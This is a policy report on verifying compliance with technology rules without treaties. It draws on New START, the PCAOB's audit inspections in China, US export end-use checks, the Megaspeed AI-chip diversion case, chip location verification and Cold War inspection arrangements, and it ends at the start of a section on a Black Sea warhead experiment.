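# Verifying compliance with technology rules by inspection and source-code review, without a treaty

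## What verification means and what a treaty adds

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a stated rule. Its best-known form comes from nuclear arms control, where rival states write the checking into the treaty itself. Governments also want to know whether the telecoms equipment they buy does anything it shouldn't, regulators want to know whether a car that passes its emissions test is as clean on the road, and exporting states want to know where their advanced chips have ended up. In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, with access close to an employee's. Treaties usually don't cover such cases, so the people doing the checking have to get access some other way. Two of their main methods are on-site inspection, in which outsiders visit the place where the regulated activity happens, and source-code review, in which they read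 and test the human-readable text of a program to judge what the program does.

### Rules, evidence and confidence

Suppose a city caps taxi fares at a fixed price per kilometre. The cap is the rule, and a company with a hundred cabs is the inspected party. The company is in compliance if no passenger pays more than the cap.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), generally advises that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single prohibited item is enough to show a violation. This advantage encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 treaty on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to ban the missiles entirely. A cap on taxi fares is a limit, so an inspector who finds a working meter must still measure what it charges.

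Monitoring means collecting information, such as passengers' receipts or the records of a device that logs every fare. Verification includes both monitoring and judging from that information whether the company followed the rules. To inspect the taxi company, city officials might visit the garage, drive a cab over a measured kilometre and read the meter. Since a modern meter is a small computer, they could also ask for its source code and work out how the program calculates fares from distance. A test drive shows only what one meter did on one afternoon. From the code, officials can also work out what a meter would do at three in the morning or on the day after they leave, provided that the cab's meter actually runs that code.

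UNIDIR defines verification as judging compliance with an agreement. This report uses the term more broadly, since the taxi company never agreed to the cap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also start from agreed rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, but they see the same benefits in domestic regulation. They distinguish whether people comply with a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. For example, proof that no driver exceeds the cap would not show that people can afford taxis.

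Verification produces assurance, the degree of justified confidence that a party is keeping the rule. Suppose the company has rigged five of its hundred meters. An inspector who tests ten cabs at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one rigged meter, and testing thirty raises that to about 84%. If the inspector instead tests ten cabs every month, chosen at random from the whole fleet each time, the chance of finding one within six months is about 96%, assuming the same number of meters stay rigged throughout. Only testing the whole fleet would give certainty. UNIDIR holds that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, and that the test for an arms agreement is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. Even a modest chance of detection may deter cheating, because the company cannot know which cabs the inspector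 will pick.

The handbook also warns of parties that break a rule and then use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". UNIDIR thinks such cases are relatively rare among states. The risk is probably greater wherever the inspected party chooses what the inspectors see.

### What a treaty supplies

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title and however many documents make it up. A "protocol" or an "exchange of notes" can therefore be a treaty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 governments signed, is a political commitment rather than a treaty because its drafters chose not to make it legally binding.

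A treaty most obviously gives inspectors a standing right of entry, so they need not give reasons or bargain for each visit. It also fixes procedures in advance, such as how much notice the host gets, how long the team may stay and what instruments it may bring. These procedures restrict inspectors as well as helping them, and UNIDIR remarks that "anytime anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable. Inspectors normally receive diplomatic privileges that protect them from harassment by the host, though the host can usually object to particular people beforehand. Treaties often set up a forum where the parties can argue about ambiguous findings. Treaty obligations also outlast a change of government, since they bind the state and not just the leaders who signed.

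UNIDIR also makes the stronger claim that a verification system cannot "legally verify compliance" by a state that has stayed outside the treaty. This claim is about legal rights, so it does not rule out all verification without a treaty. The same handbook describes Landmine Monitor, a consortium of non-governmental groups whose researchers gather facts on every country's conduct, whether or not the country has joined the convention banning landmines. Anyone may collect evidence from open sources, but entering a site requires permission or the power to insist on entry.

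A verification treaty does not provide enforcement. Inspectors can report a breach but cannot end it, and UNIDIR states that verification is no substitute for credible enforcement. The handbook identifies the Security Council as the only United Nations body able to make binding, enforceable decisions, but the Council is of limited use against a state that holds a veto there.

### The New START record

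New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had every feature just described, and the inspections still stopped. It capped each side at 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and also limited the missiles, bombers and launchers themselves. Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. In the first year both used all 18, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and the two governments exchanged about 1,800 notifications of events such as bomber movements.

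The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START by 1 February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a digest published for the American Society of International Law. Nine years at the full 36 inspections a year make 324, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts only two by each side in 2020, which brings the total to 328. Both governments therefore appear to have used every visit open to them until the pandemic.

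The United States and Russia halted New START inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that talks on restarting them began in mid-2021 but failed. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and within about a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. The treaty's protocol contained an exemption clause. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from traveling, so restarting inspections would create what the article quotes as "unilateral advantages" for the United States. The State Department replied that the clause covered particular conditions at particular sites and that Russia had named none. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was the forum for settling such disputes, but Russia called off its November meeting four days before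 it was due to open.

In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia non-compliant for refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission. Neither finding concerned the number of weapons. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and by then American inspectors had been absent for two and a half years. Kelemen (2023) reported for the broadcaster NPR that there were no signs that Russia was going over the limits, but also quoted Steven Pifer of Stanford University, who said that a longer gap would "raise questions about the ability to deter cheating". Russia may well have stayed within the limits throughout, but the United States had lost much of its basis for saying so, although it still had its satellites.

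President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. As countermeasures, it withheld its own data update in March and its routine notifications in June, but inspections did not resume.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one five-year extension it allowed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the United States had still not accepted a Russian offer to keep the limits in place, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Averre (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, that President Trump wanted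 a better agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), so inspections are even further off.

The treaty got two hostile militaries to let each other's officers onto their bases hundreds of times. It also gave Russia's refusal in 2022 a definite meaning. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier can presume a violation from a party's refusal to cooperate, and that the rules can make the refusal a violation in itself. The rules can do this only if the party owed access in the first place. If the taxi company has no duty to open its garage, its refusal may show only that it likes privacy. But the treaty could not get an inspector onto a Russian base once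 Moscow had decided against it. New START is a hard case, since nobody could compel either side. A weaker state, or one with more to lose from exclusion, might have behaved differently, and the pressure on such a state need not come from a treaty.

### Other grounds for entry

Without a treaty, inspectors can gain access on several other grounds. National law can empower a regulator to enter premises in its own territory, as the city might enter the taxi garage. A licence or contract can make inspection a condition of a permit or sale, so that the buyer of a controlled item accepts later visits from the exporting government. Parties beyond a regulator's reach may admit inspectors to keep their access to a market's customers or investors, which is how the PCAOB, the American overseer of company auditors, gained access in China. A political commitment can include inspection, as the 1986 Stockholm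 Document did for military exercises in Europe. A party can also invite outsiders in, usually because it wants others to believe something about it.

### Six conditions

These alternatives suggest that inspectors can verify compliance if they have access, coverage, tolerable confidentiality, legibility, correspondence and independence. None of these six conditions strictly needs a treaty, though a treaty may well make some of them easier to meet or longer-lasting. Each condition needs testing against real cases, because strength in one does not make up for the absence of another.

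Access means that inspectors can enter and can return for later visits. In the taxi example, a single visit had a 42% chance of finding a rigged meter and six monthly visits had a 96% chance, so a company that cancels the later visits removes most of the risk of discovery.

Coverage means that the places and records inspectors may see include those where a breach would occur. Baker and colleagues divide verification for AI into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Similarly, a taxi company with an undeclared second garage could pass the first kind of check and fail the second.

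The confidentiality condition holds when the inspected party can show what the inspector needs without revealing secrets it is unwilling to give up. The meter's manufacturer will not want rivals to read its code, and the company may have good reasons to keep its customers' journeys private. The word "tolerable" allows for some leakage, as long as both sides can accept it.

Legibility requires that a competent inspector can tell compliance from breach by examining what they are shown. A fare meter is relatively easy to check because the rule and the reading are both numbers. Compliance is harder to judge when the rule uses a word like "safe" or the program runs to millions of lines.

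Correspondence requires that the thing inspected be the thing in use. Reviewers may have read every line of a compliant meter program while the cabs run a different one. Even if the programs match during the review, the company can install an update the next day.

The last condition, independence, is that the evidence would have looked different if the inspected party had been cheating. It fails when the party supplies the evidence and nobody can check it separately. The inspector is then trusting the party, in the sense of relying on its word, even if the inspector doubts its honesty. If the taxi company chooses the ten cabs instead of the inspector drawing them at random, all ten meters will read correctly in the first month and in the sixth, whether there are five rigged cabs on the road or none.

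## Access won through law, licences and markets

The United States had little left to withhold from Russia when Russia refused inspections in 2022. Many other inspected parties want a licence, a stock-market listing or a chip that only one country's firms can design, and whoever controls access to it can require inspection in return. Huawei let British reviewers read its source code largely so that it could keep selling equipment to British telephone networks.

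### Regulators on home ground

The simplest case is domestic. A legislature gives a regulator the power to enter business premises, and a firm that refuses entry ends up in court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the contractor. But the court also held that an inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a breach at the firm, by showing that it had been chosen under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. American regulators therefore probably lost little access, and the ruling pushed them towards choosing sites in a way that the inspected firms can't influence.

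Audit regulation also rests on national law. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and open its files. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditor checked and why the results seemed satisfactory. A firm that refuses access can lose its registration, and then it can no longer audit US-listed companies.

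The act also applies to foreign accounting firms, but an American court can do little about a firm in Shanghai whose government has told it to withhold its files.

### American audit inspectors in China

The rules in this case cover company accounts, not technology, but the access problem is the same. American inspectors needed to read sensitive files in a country whose government forbade it, and no treaty gave them the right to do so.

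Chinese companies had raised money in New York since the 1990s. Their auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong registered with the PCAOB, but Beijing treated audit papers as possible state secrets and kept the board's inspectors out. A 2013 agreement allowed the board to request documents in enforcement cases, but it produced little. A Chinese securities law that took effect in March 2020 barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China directly. The companies kept their listings throughout, so Beijing faced no penalty for refusing inspections.

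The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act introduced a penalty for refusing inspections in December 2020, some months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented sales. The act covers companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot fully inspect because of a foreign government's position. After three such years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, must ban trading in the company's shares. Congress later cut the three years to two. Because the SEC has no discretion after that period, Beijing could not expect to avoid a ban by bargaining with it, and could only hope to persuade the PCAOB that access was good enough.

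In December 2021 the board formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. Beijing began to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese officials lead any on-site inspection. GlobalCapital's *The week in review* described the change as easing the rule.

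On 26 August 2022 the board signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and its finance ministry. By the board's account, the protocol has three main terms:

- The board alone chooses which firms and which audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese side.
- Inspectors see complete work papers with nothing blacked out, and may keep the information they need.
- Inspectors may interview, and take testimony from, anyone who worked on the audits.

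The Chinese regulator described the same deal slightly differently, saying that the Americans obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, who also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be accurate, although an accountant may well speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room. Congress set up the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation, so the protocol would be hard to class as a treaty between states.

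More than thirty inspectors arrived in Hong Kong in September and spent nine weeks reviewing eight audits by two firms, KPMG in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022) reported the board's announcement in December that it had secured full access for the first time. The board also withdrew its finding of the year before. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, its chair, Erica Williams, warned that the news was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms.

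The results, published in 2023, showed serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Williams called the rates "unacceptable", Nicodemus reported in the trade publication Compliance Week. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The poor results offer some reassurance about the access, because inspectors would probably have found less if the Chinese side had shown them only tidied files. That inference is far from certain, since a host can reveal minor problems and still withhold the worst ones.

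The inspections also led the board to announce penalties of $7.9 million in November 2023 against three Chinese firms and some of their staff. PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong paid $7 million of this because employees had shared answers to internal training tests.

Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of the listing and thin trading, but leaving would also eventually put their audits outside the PCAOB's remit. Market access gives regulators leverage only over companies that want to stay, and those with the most sensitive files may be the most willing to leave.

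Doubts about the deal resurfaced in 2026. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that no head of the board had visited the mainland since the agreement took effect, and that the American side insisted on the same standards as elsewhere and on continued full access. The visit confirms that inspectors still had access after four years, on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. It does little to settle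 Atkins's suspicion, because a chairman watching an inspection cannot see files that the firm has left out.

### How an end-use check works

Market access gives less leverage over a company that buys a machine, which may need the seller only once, than over an audit firm, which needs the American market every year. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faces this difficulty with goods that have both military and civilian uses. When such an export needs a licence, the licence names the buyer, the destination and the permitted use. The bureau uses end-use checks to verify these details, some before it grants the licence and some after the goods arrive.

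Analysts begin a check by searching licence applications and shipping records for warning signs, such as a new company that orders far more than its business could need, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. They pass the case to an export control officer at an American embassy, or to agents who fly out from the United States for a batch of visits. The officer obtains the host government's agreement where necessary and arranges a date with the company.

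At the site, the officer asks what the item is for, compares its serial number with the one on the invoice and checks whether the company has installed it and is using it as promised. If the item is gone, the company has to explain where it went. A company that the bureau cannot vouch for may go on the Unverified List. It then loses licence exemptions and must sign a statement of intended use before it can receive even goods that need no licence. A company that the government considers a security risk may go on the Entity List. It can then buy American technology only under licence, which the government often refuses.

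American officers have no police powers abroad, so end-use visits depend on consent. In April 2004 the United States and China exchanged letters, known as the End-Use Visit Understanding, under which China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend them. The understanding gave the United States no way to speed up a slow reply. By 2022 many requests had gone unanswered, partly because of the pandemic.

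In October 2022 the bureau announced that it would penalise companies whose governments blocked checks. If the host government hasn't allowed a visit within 60 days of a request, the bureau begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days it begins the process for the Entity List. This seems unfair to a firm with nothing to hide, which is penalised for its government's actions, but it gives the firm a strong reason to press its ministry to schedule the visit.

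The threat persuaded China to allow visits, but not Russia. The bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. By mid-December China had allowed enough visits for 25 Chinese organisations to come off the list. Russia allowed none, and the bureau moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. China still had a great deal of trade to protect, while Russia had very little because of the sweeping American export controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine.

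The effort is small for the volume of trade. About a dozen export control officers work abroad, and in recent years the bureau has completed somewhat more than a thousand checks annually. For much of that time, one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Washington has therefore relied on others. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the machines they had bought, according to another Fortune report (2025).

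Local police can raid premises and bring charges, which a visiting officer cannot do. In early 2025 the Singaporean authorities raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying paperwork about Nvidia chips, according to a list of cases from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. The paperwork gave Malaysia as the destination, but the chips were on their way to China. The same list quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, as worrying that the smuggling his staff catch is "just the tip of the iceberg".

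### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was visited repeatedly, but by December 2026 the public still did not know whether all its chips were where they should be. Senator Cotton's office describes it as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud company. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint timeline that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November. Megaspeed was suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China.

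Late in 2024, BIS inspectors visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. The New York Times reported the visit, according to Tom's Hardware, but the official timeline omits it. Data centres rarely leave equipment this expensive idle, so the crates suggested that somebody planned to ship the servers elsewhere. But a site waiting for its power supply could have looked much the same, so the inspectors could not tell from what they saw where the servers would go next.

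The two departments do confirm a later visit, in June 2025, when BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officers carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The timeline doesn't give the result or name the site. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests the site was in Singapore, while press reports placed many of the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. The statement also defended the Commerce Department, which was then under heavy criticism, and credited the secretary by name for "excellent work". It is good evidence that the visit took place, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the check found.

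Nvidia also sent its own staff to check on Megaspeed's chips. The fullest account is in Crypto News Navigator, a minor outlet, so the details call for some caution. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it had identified "substantially" all of them and planned to go back. At the data centres, its teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, far fewer than had been imported. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and that nothing had gone to China, but declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference.

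Counting chips is useful only if there is a reliable total to compare the count with, and the published totals for Megaspeed differ widely. Senator Cotton's office puts its imports at over $4.6 billion. A letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts its purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. Another, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), puts the total at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. The periods differ by some months, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of $7 billion. An inspector who found $5 billion worth of chips in Megaspeed's buildings would have accounted for all of the lowest total but less than half of the highest.

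Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the evidence so far suggests that this did not end the deliveries either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reported Bloomberg's later finding that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. Other companies build and sell servers that contain Nvidia's chips, and the later shipments may have come through them.

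Nvidia was also a doubtful inspector, because it had billions of dollars of sales to defend and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) reports that he conceded under questioning that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, though he was referring to smuggling in general and not to Megaspeed.

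The two governments had gained entry, but it is much less clear that they used it well. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had permitted the approach. Later that year Commerce paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) labels these claims allegations and records the department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". Singapore's government asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

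The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the June check. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but its rule contains no finding that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. The authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says it cooperated with the American inspections.

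### Chips that stay put and serve China anyway

Even a perfect count, with every server in its rack and every serial number correct, might not have shown how Megaspeed's customers were using the chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the company's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China over the internet, according to Cherney, who covered a senator's letter about the claims for Reuters. The export rules of the time restricted where a chip could go but did not stop Chinese developers from renting the same chips in a foreign data centre.

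In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap, and it took effect on 19 November. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

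Compliance with the new rule is harder to inspect. Inspectors can count chips during a visit, but they cannot see who is renting them. For that they would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of who connected and from where. The data-centre operator keeps all of these records, and a customer can rent through a shell company that the operator may know little about. The new rule therefore covers a way around the export controls that the old one did not, but most of the evidence for compliance now comes from the inspected party.

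Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which identifies individual chips and their locations, is a partial remedy. It can cover more than 100,000 chips already in use in data centres, and customers can use it to prepare for BIS audits, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). A customer who has illegally resold chips has no reason to run it on them. Auditors would notice the missing chips only if they already knew how many to expect, and that number is in dispute at Megaspeed.

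### Locating chips by law

Some American legislators want to build the check into the product. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. Licensed exporters would have to report any chip diversion or tampering with the mechanism that they learned of.

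One way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and equipment along the way adds delay.

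A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up, and a delay only makes the chip seem farther away. The method is therefore partly independent of the owner's word, unlike a declared address, provided that nobody can copy the key out of the chip. It also requires no site visit or visa. But a slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because congestion causes the same delay, and a chip that never replies may be in China or may just be packed in a crate. Location also doesn't show who is renting the chip, so even under a strict law of this kind, compliance with the November rule would have to be checked by other methods.

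The Megaspeed affair has given such proposals more support. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the smuggling of chips and remote access to them unacceptable (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Democrats who expect to lead two Senate committees from January 2027 have told Nvidia that its answers to their questions will inform export-control legislation. In December 2026, however, Rhodium Group treated robust enforcement by the administration and Congress as only one of two scenarios, and thought a muddled outcome between the two more likely.

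### Does access outlast the leverage?

Much of the evidence fits the sceptical view that access of this kind lasts only as long as the leverage behind it. Chinese auditors kept inspectors out while refusal carried no penalty, and let them in twenty months after Congress penalised it. In 2022 the threat of blacklisting persuaded China, which had trade to lose, to allow inspections, but it did not persuade Russia, which had little trade left to protect.

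The leverage may also shrink. Companies can list their shares in Hong Kong, and Beijing is trying to do without American chips. Rhodium Group estimates that under strict American controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would be 17 times that available to Chinese firms if China's own chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows fast. Fast growth would give Chinese buyers less reason to accept American conditions, and each use of the leverage gives them another reason to look for other suppliers.

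Treaty access can lapse too, as New START shows. Russia was still bound by the treaty when it refused inspections in August 2022, the same month China agreed to admit American auditors without a treaty. Like a treaty, the delisting law and the 60-day rule make the meaning of a refusal clear by stating the consequences in advance. But they are not reciprocal. Russian officers inspected American bases under New START, which gave Russia its own reason to keep the system going. Chinese regulators get nothing comparable from the PCAOB and gain only by avoiding a penalty.

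The sceptic is therefore broadly right, though the point separates treaties from other arrangements less than it seems to. It is more useful to distinguish leverage that works automatically from leverage that somebody must decide to use. The delisting law required the SEC to act once the board had made its finding. The Entity List depends on a committee of officials from several departments, who have other things to weigh, such as Nvidia's sales or a coming summit with China. The United States had plenty of leverage over Megaspeed, but according to reports described by Rhodium Group, Commerce stalled the company's listing for months while the Treasury secretary and others pressed for it.

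A threat also wins more access before the government carries it out than after. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026, eleven days before the blacklisting, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Megaspeed is paying for the count, so the count may not be independent. The company is now on the Entity List and can expect to be refused American technology, so Washington can offer it little in exchange for access to the chips except a way off the list.

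## Access granted by political promise or invitation

China let American audit inspectors in to keep its companies listed on American stock exchanges. Governments have also admitted foreign inspectors when no treaty required it and the law of the inspectors' country didn't apply to them. Some were partly motivated by sanctions relief or food aid, but each could have refused, and most agreed because they wanted other governments to believe what they said.

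### The Stockholm Document

Governments in Cold War Europe wanted warning of each other's military exercises because an army can use one to hide preparations for an invasion. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act called for 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops and encouraged states to invite observers. Over the next ten years, compliance varied "from spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986).

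In September 1986 the 35 Helsinki states agreed on stricter rules in Stockholm. They would announce exercises 42 days ahead if these involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and would invite observers to the larger ones, from 17,000 troops. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) describes the measures as "politically binding", which makes them a political commitment like the Final Act. The inspection rules are nevertheless as detailed as a treaty's:

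- Any state that doubts another's compliance may name an area and ask to inspect it from the ground, from the air or both.
- The host must reply within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. It cannot delay the visit by disputing the reasons for it.
- Up to four inspectors get 48 hours in the area with their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and their government sends the report to all the participating states.

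No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Inspectors may not enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, and the host may close other sensitive points if it keeps them small. The quota left a loophole, since a state's allies could use up the three inspections. The states appear to have addressed this in a statement attached to the document, where they promised not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system.

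The Soviet Union had resisted outside inspectors for decades, but in August 1986 its ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference that it could accept on-site inspections (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*, 1986). Washington had insisted that there would be no agreement without them. SIPRI (1988) also links the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's economic plans, which depended on moving resources from the military to civilian industry. But in separate talks on troop cuts in central Europe, NATO asked for 30 inspections a year, and the Soviet side would agree to only a handful.

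At a hearing soon after the conference, Senator D'Amato welcomed the first inspection provisions in any East-West agreement but wanted to see "if and how" the parties would carry them out (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures*, 1986). The United States tested the provisions in late August 1987, when four American inspectors went to a Soviet exercise near Minsk. It was the first such inspection on Soviet soil. The inspectors found no breach and reported that their hosts had cooperated. Four people cannot count 13,000 soldiers precisely in two days, but they can probably tell an ordinary exercise from an army massing to attack, which was the most important breach to detect.

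Stars and Stripes (1987) quoted a Soviet official, Kunsevich, who hoped that recent "positive steps" of this kind would make the United States reconsider producing new chemical weapons. The practice also spread beyond the superpowers. West German inspectors visited an East German exercise in August 1988.

The Stockholm promise lasted longer than many treaties, and the participating states expanded it in a series of Vienna Documents from 1990 onwards. Seven countries, including Ukraine and Poland, inspected the area of a large Russian-Belarusian exercise in 2017, according to Interfax's *Representatives from 7 states inspect Zapad 2017 exercise area* (2017). When the exercise returned to Belarus in September 2025, while Belarus was rebuilding its relations with Washington, two American soldiers came as observers. *US soldiers as observers at Russian-Belarusian military drills* (2025) reports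 that the Belarusian defence minister ordered that they get the best seats and see whatever interested them. Under this kind of invitation, the host decides what to show a country it wants better relations with, whereas the Stockholm rules let a hostile neighbour choose the area to inspect.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States to do the same. One of the Reagan administration's objections was that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. In 1963 governments had failed to agree even on the number of inspections. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to show that verification was possible. The American government was not a party to the agreement.

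University seismologists set up the first of three stations in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site, on 9 July 1986. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, describe the arrangement. Workers lowered instruments into boreholes drilled 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic. Soviet staff lived at the stations, and the Americans visited from a nearby headquarters. American foundations paid for most of the American share. The agreement was reciprocal, with three matching stations planned around the American test site in Nevada.

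The stations could help with an existing dispute as well as a future ban. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were larger. Analysts estimated the size of a test from its seismic magnitude, roughly by the formula

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield),

where *a* depends on the local rock. The rock under Kazakhstan seemed to absorb less of the signal than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion of a given size would produce a higher magnitude there. If *b* is about 0.8 and an analyst who relies on the Nevada formula overlooks a difference of 0.3 in *a*, a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 356 kilotons. Measurements close to the Soviet site could reduce this error and so make the evidence more legible.

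In 1987 the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the test site to demonstrate how sensitive the stations were. Twenty tons is 7,500 times smaller than the treaty's limit, although the scientists knew exactly when and where to look. Moscow made the Americans switch off their instruments during Soviet nuclear tests, which resumed in February 1987. The project therefore showed that a ban could be monitored from inside the country, but it did not check what the Soviet Union was actually doing.

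### Measuring a warhead in the Black Sea

Two years later the same partners moved on to nuclear warheads on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit long-range sea-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead. Washington replied that nobody could verify such limits, because the missiles were small and the nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. The US Navy also opposed Soviet inspections of its ships (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990, *The Black Sea Experiment*). The Soviet government decided to demonstrate verification on one of its own ships.

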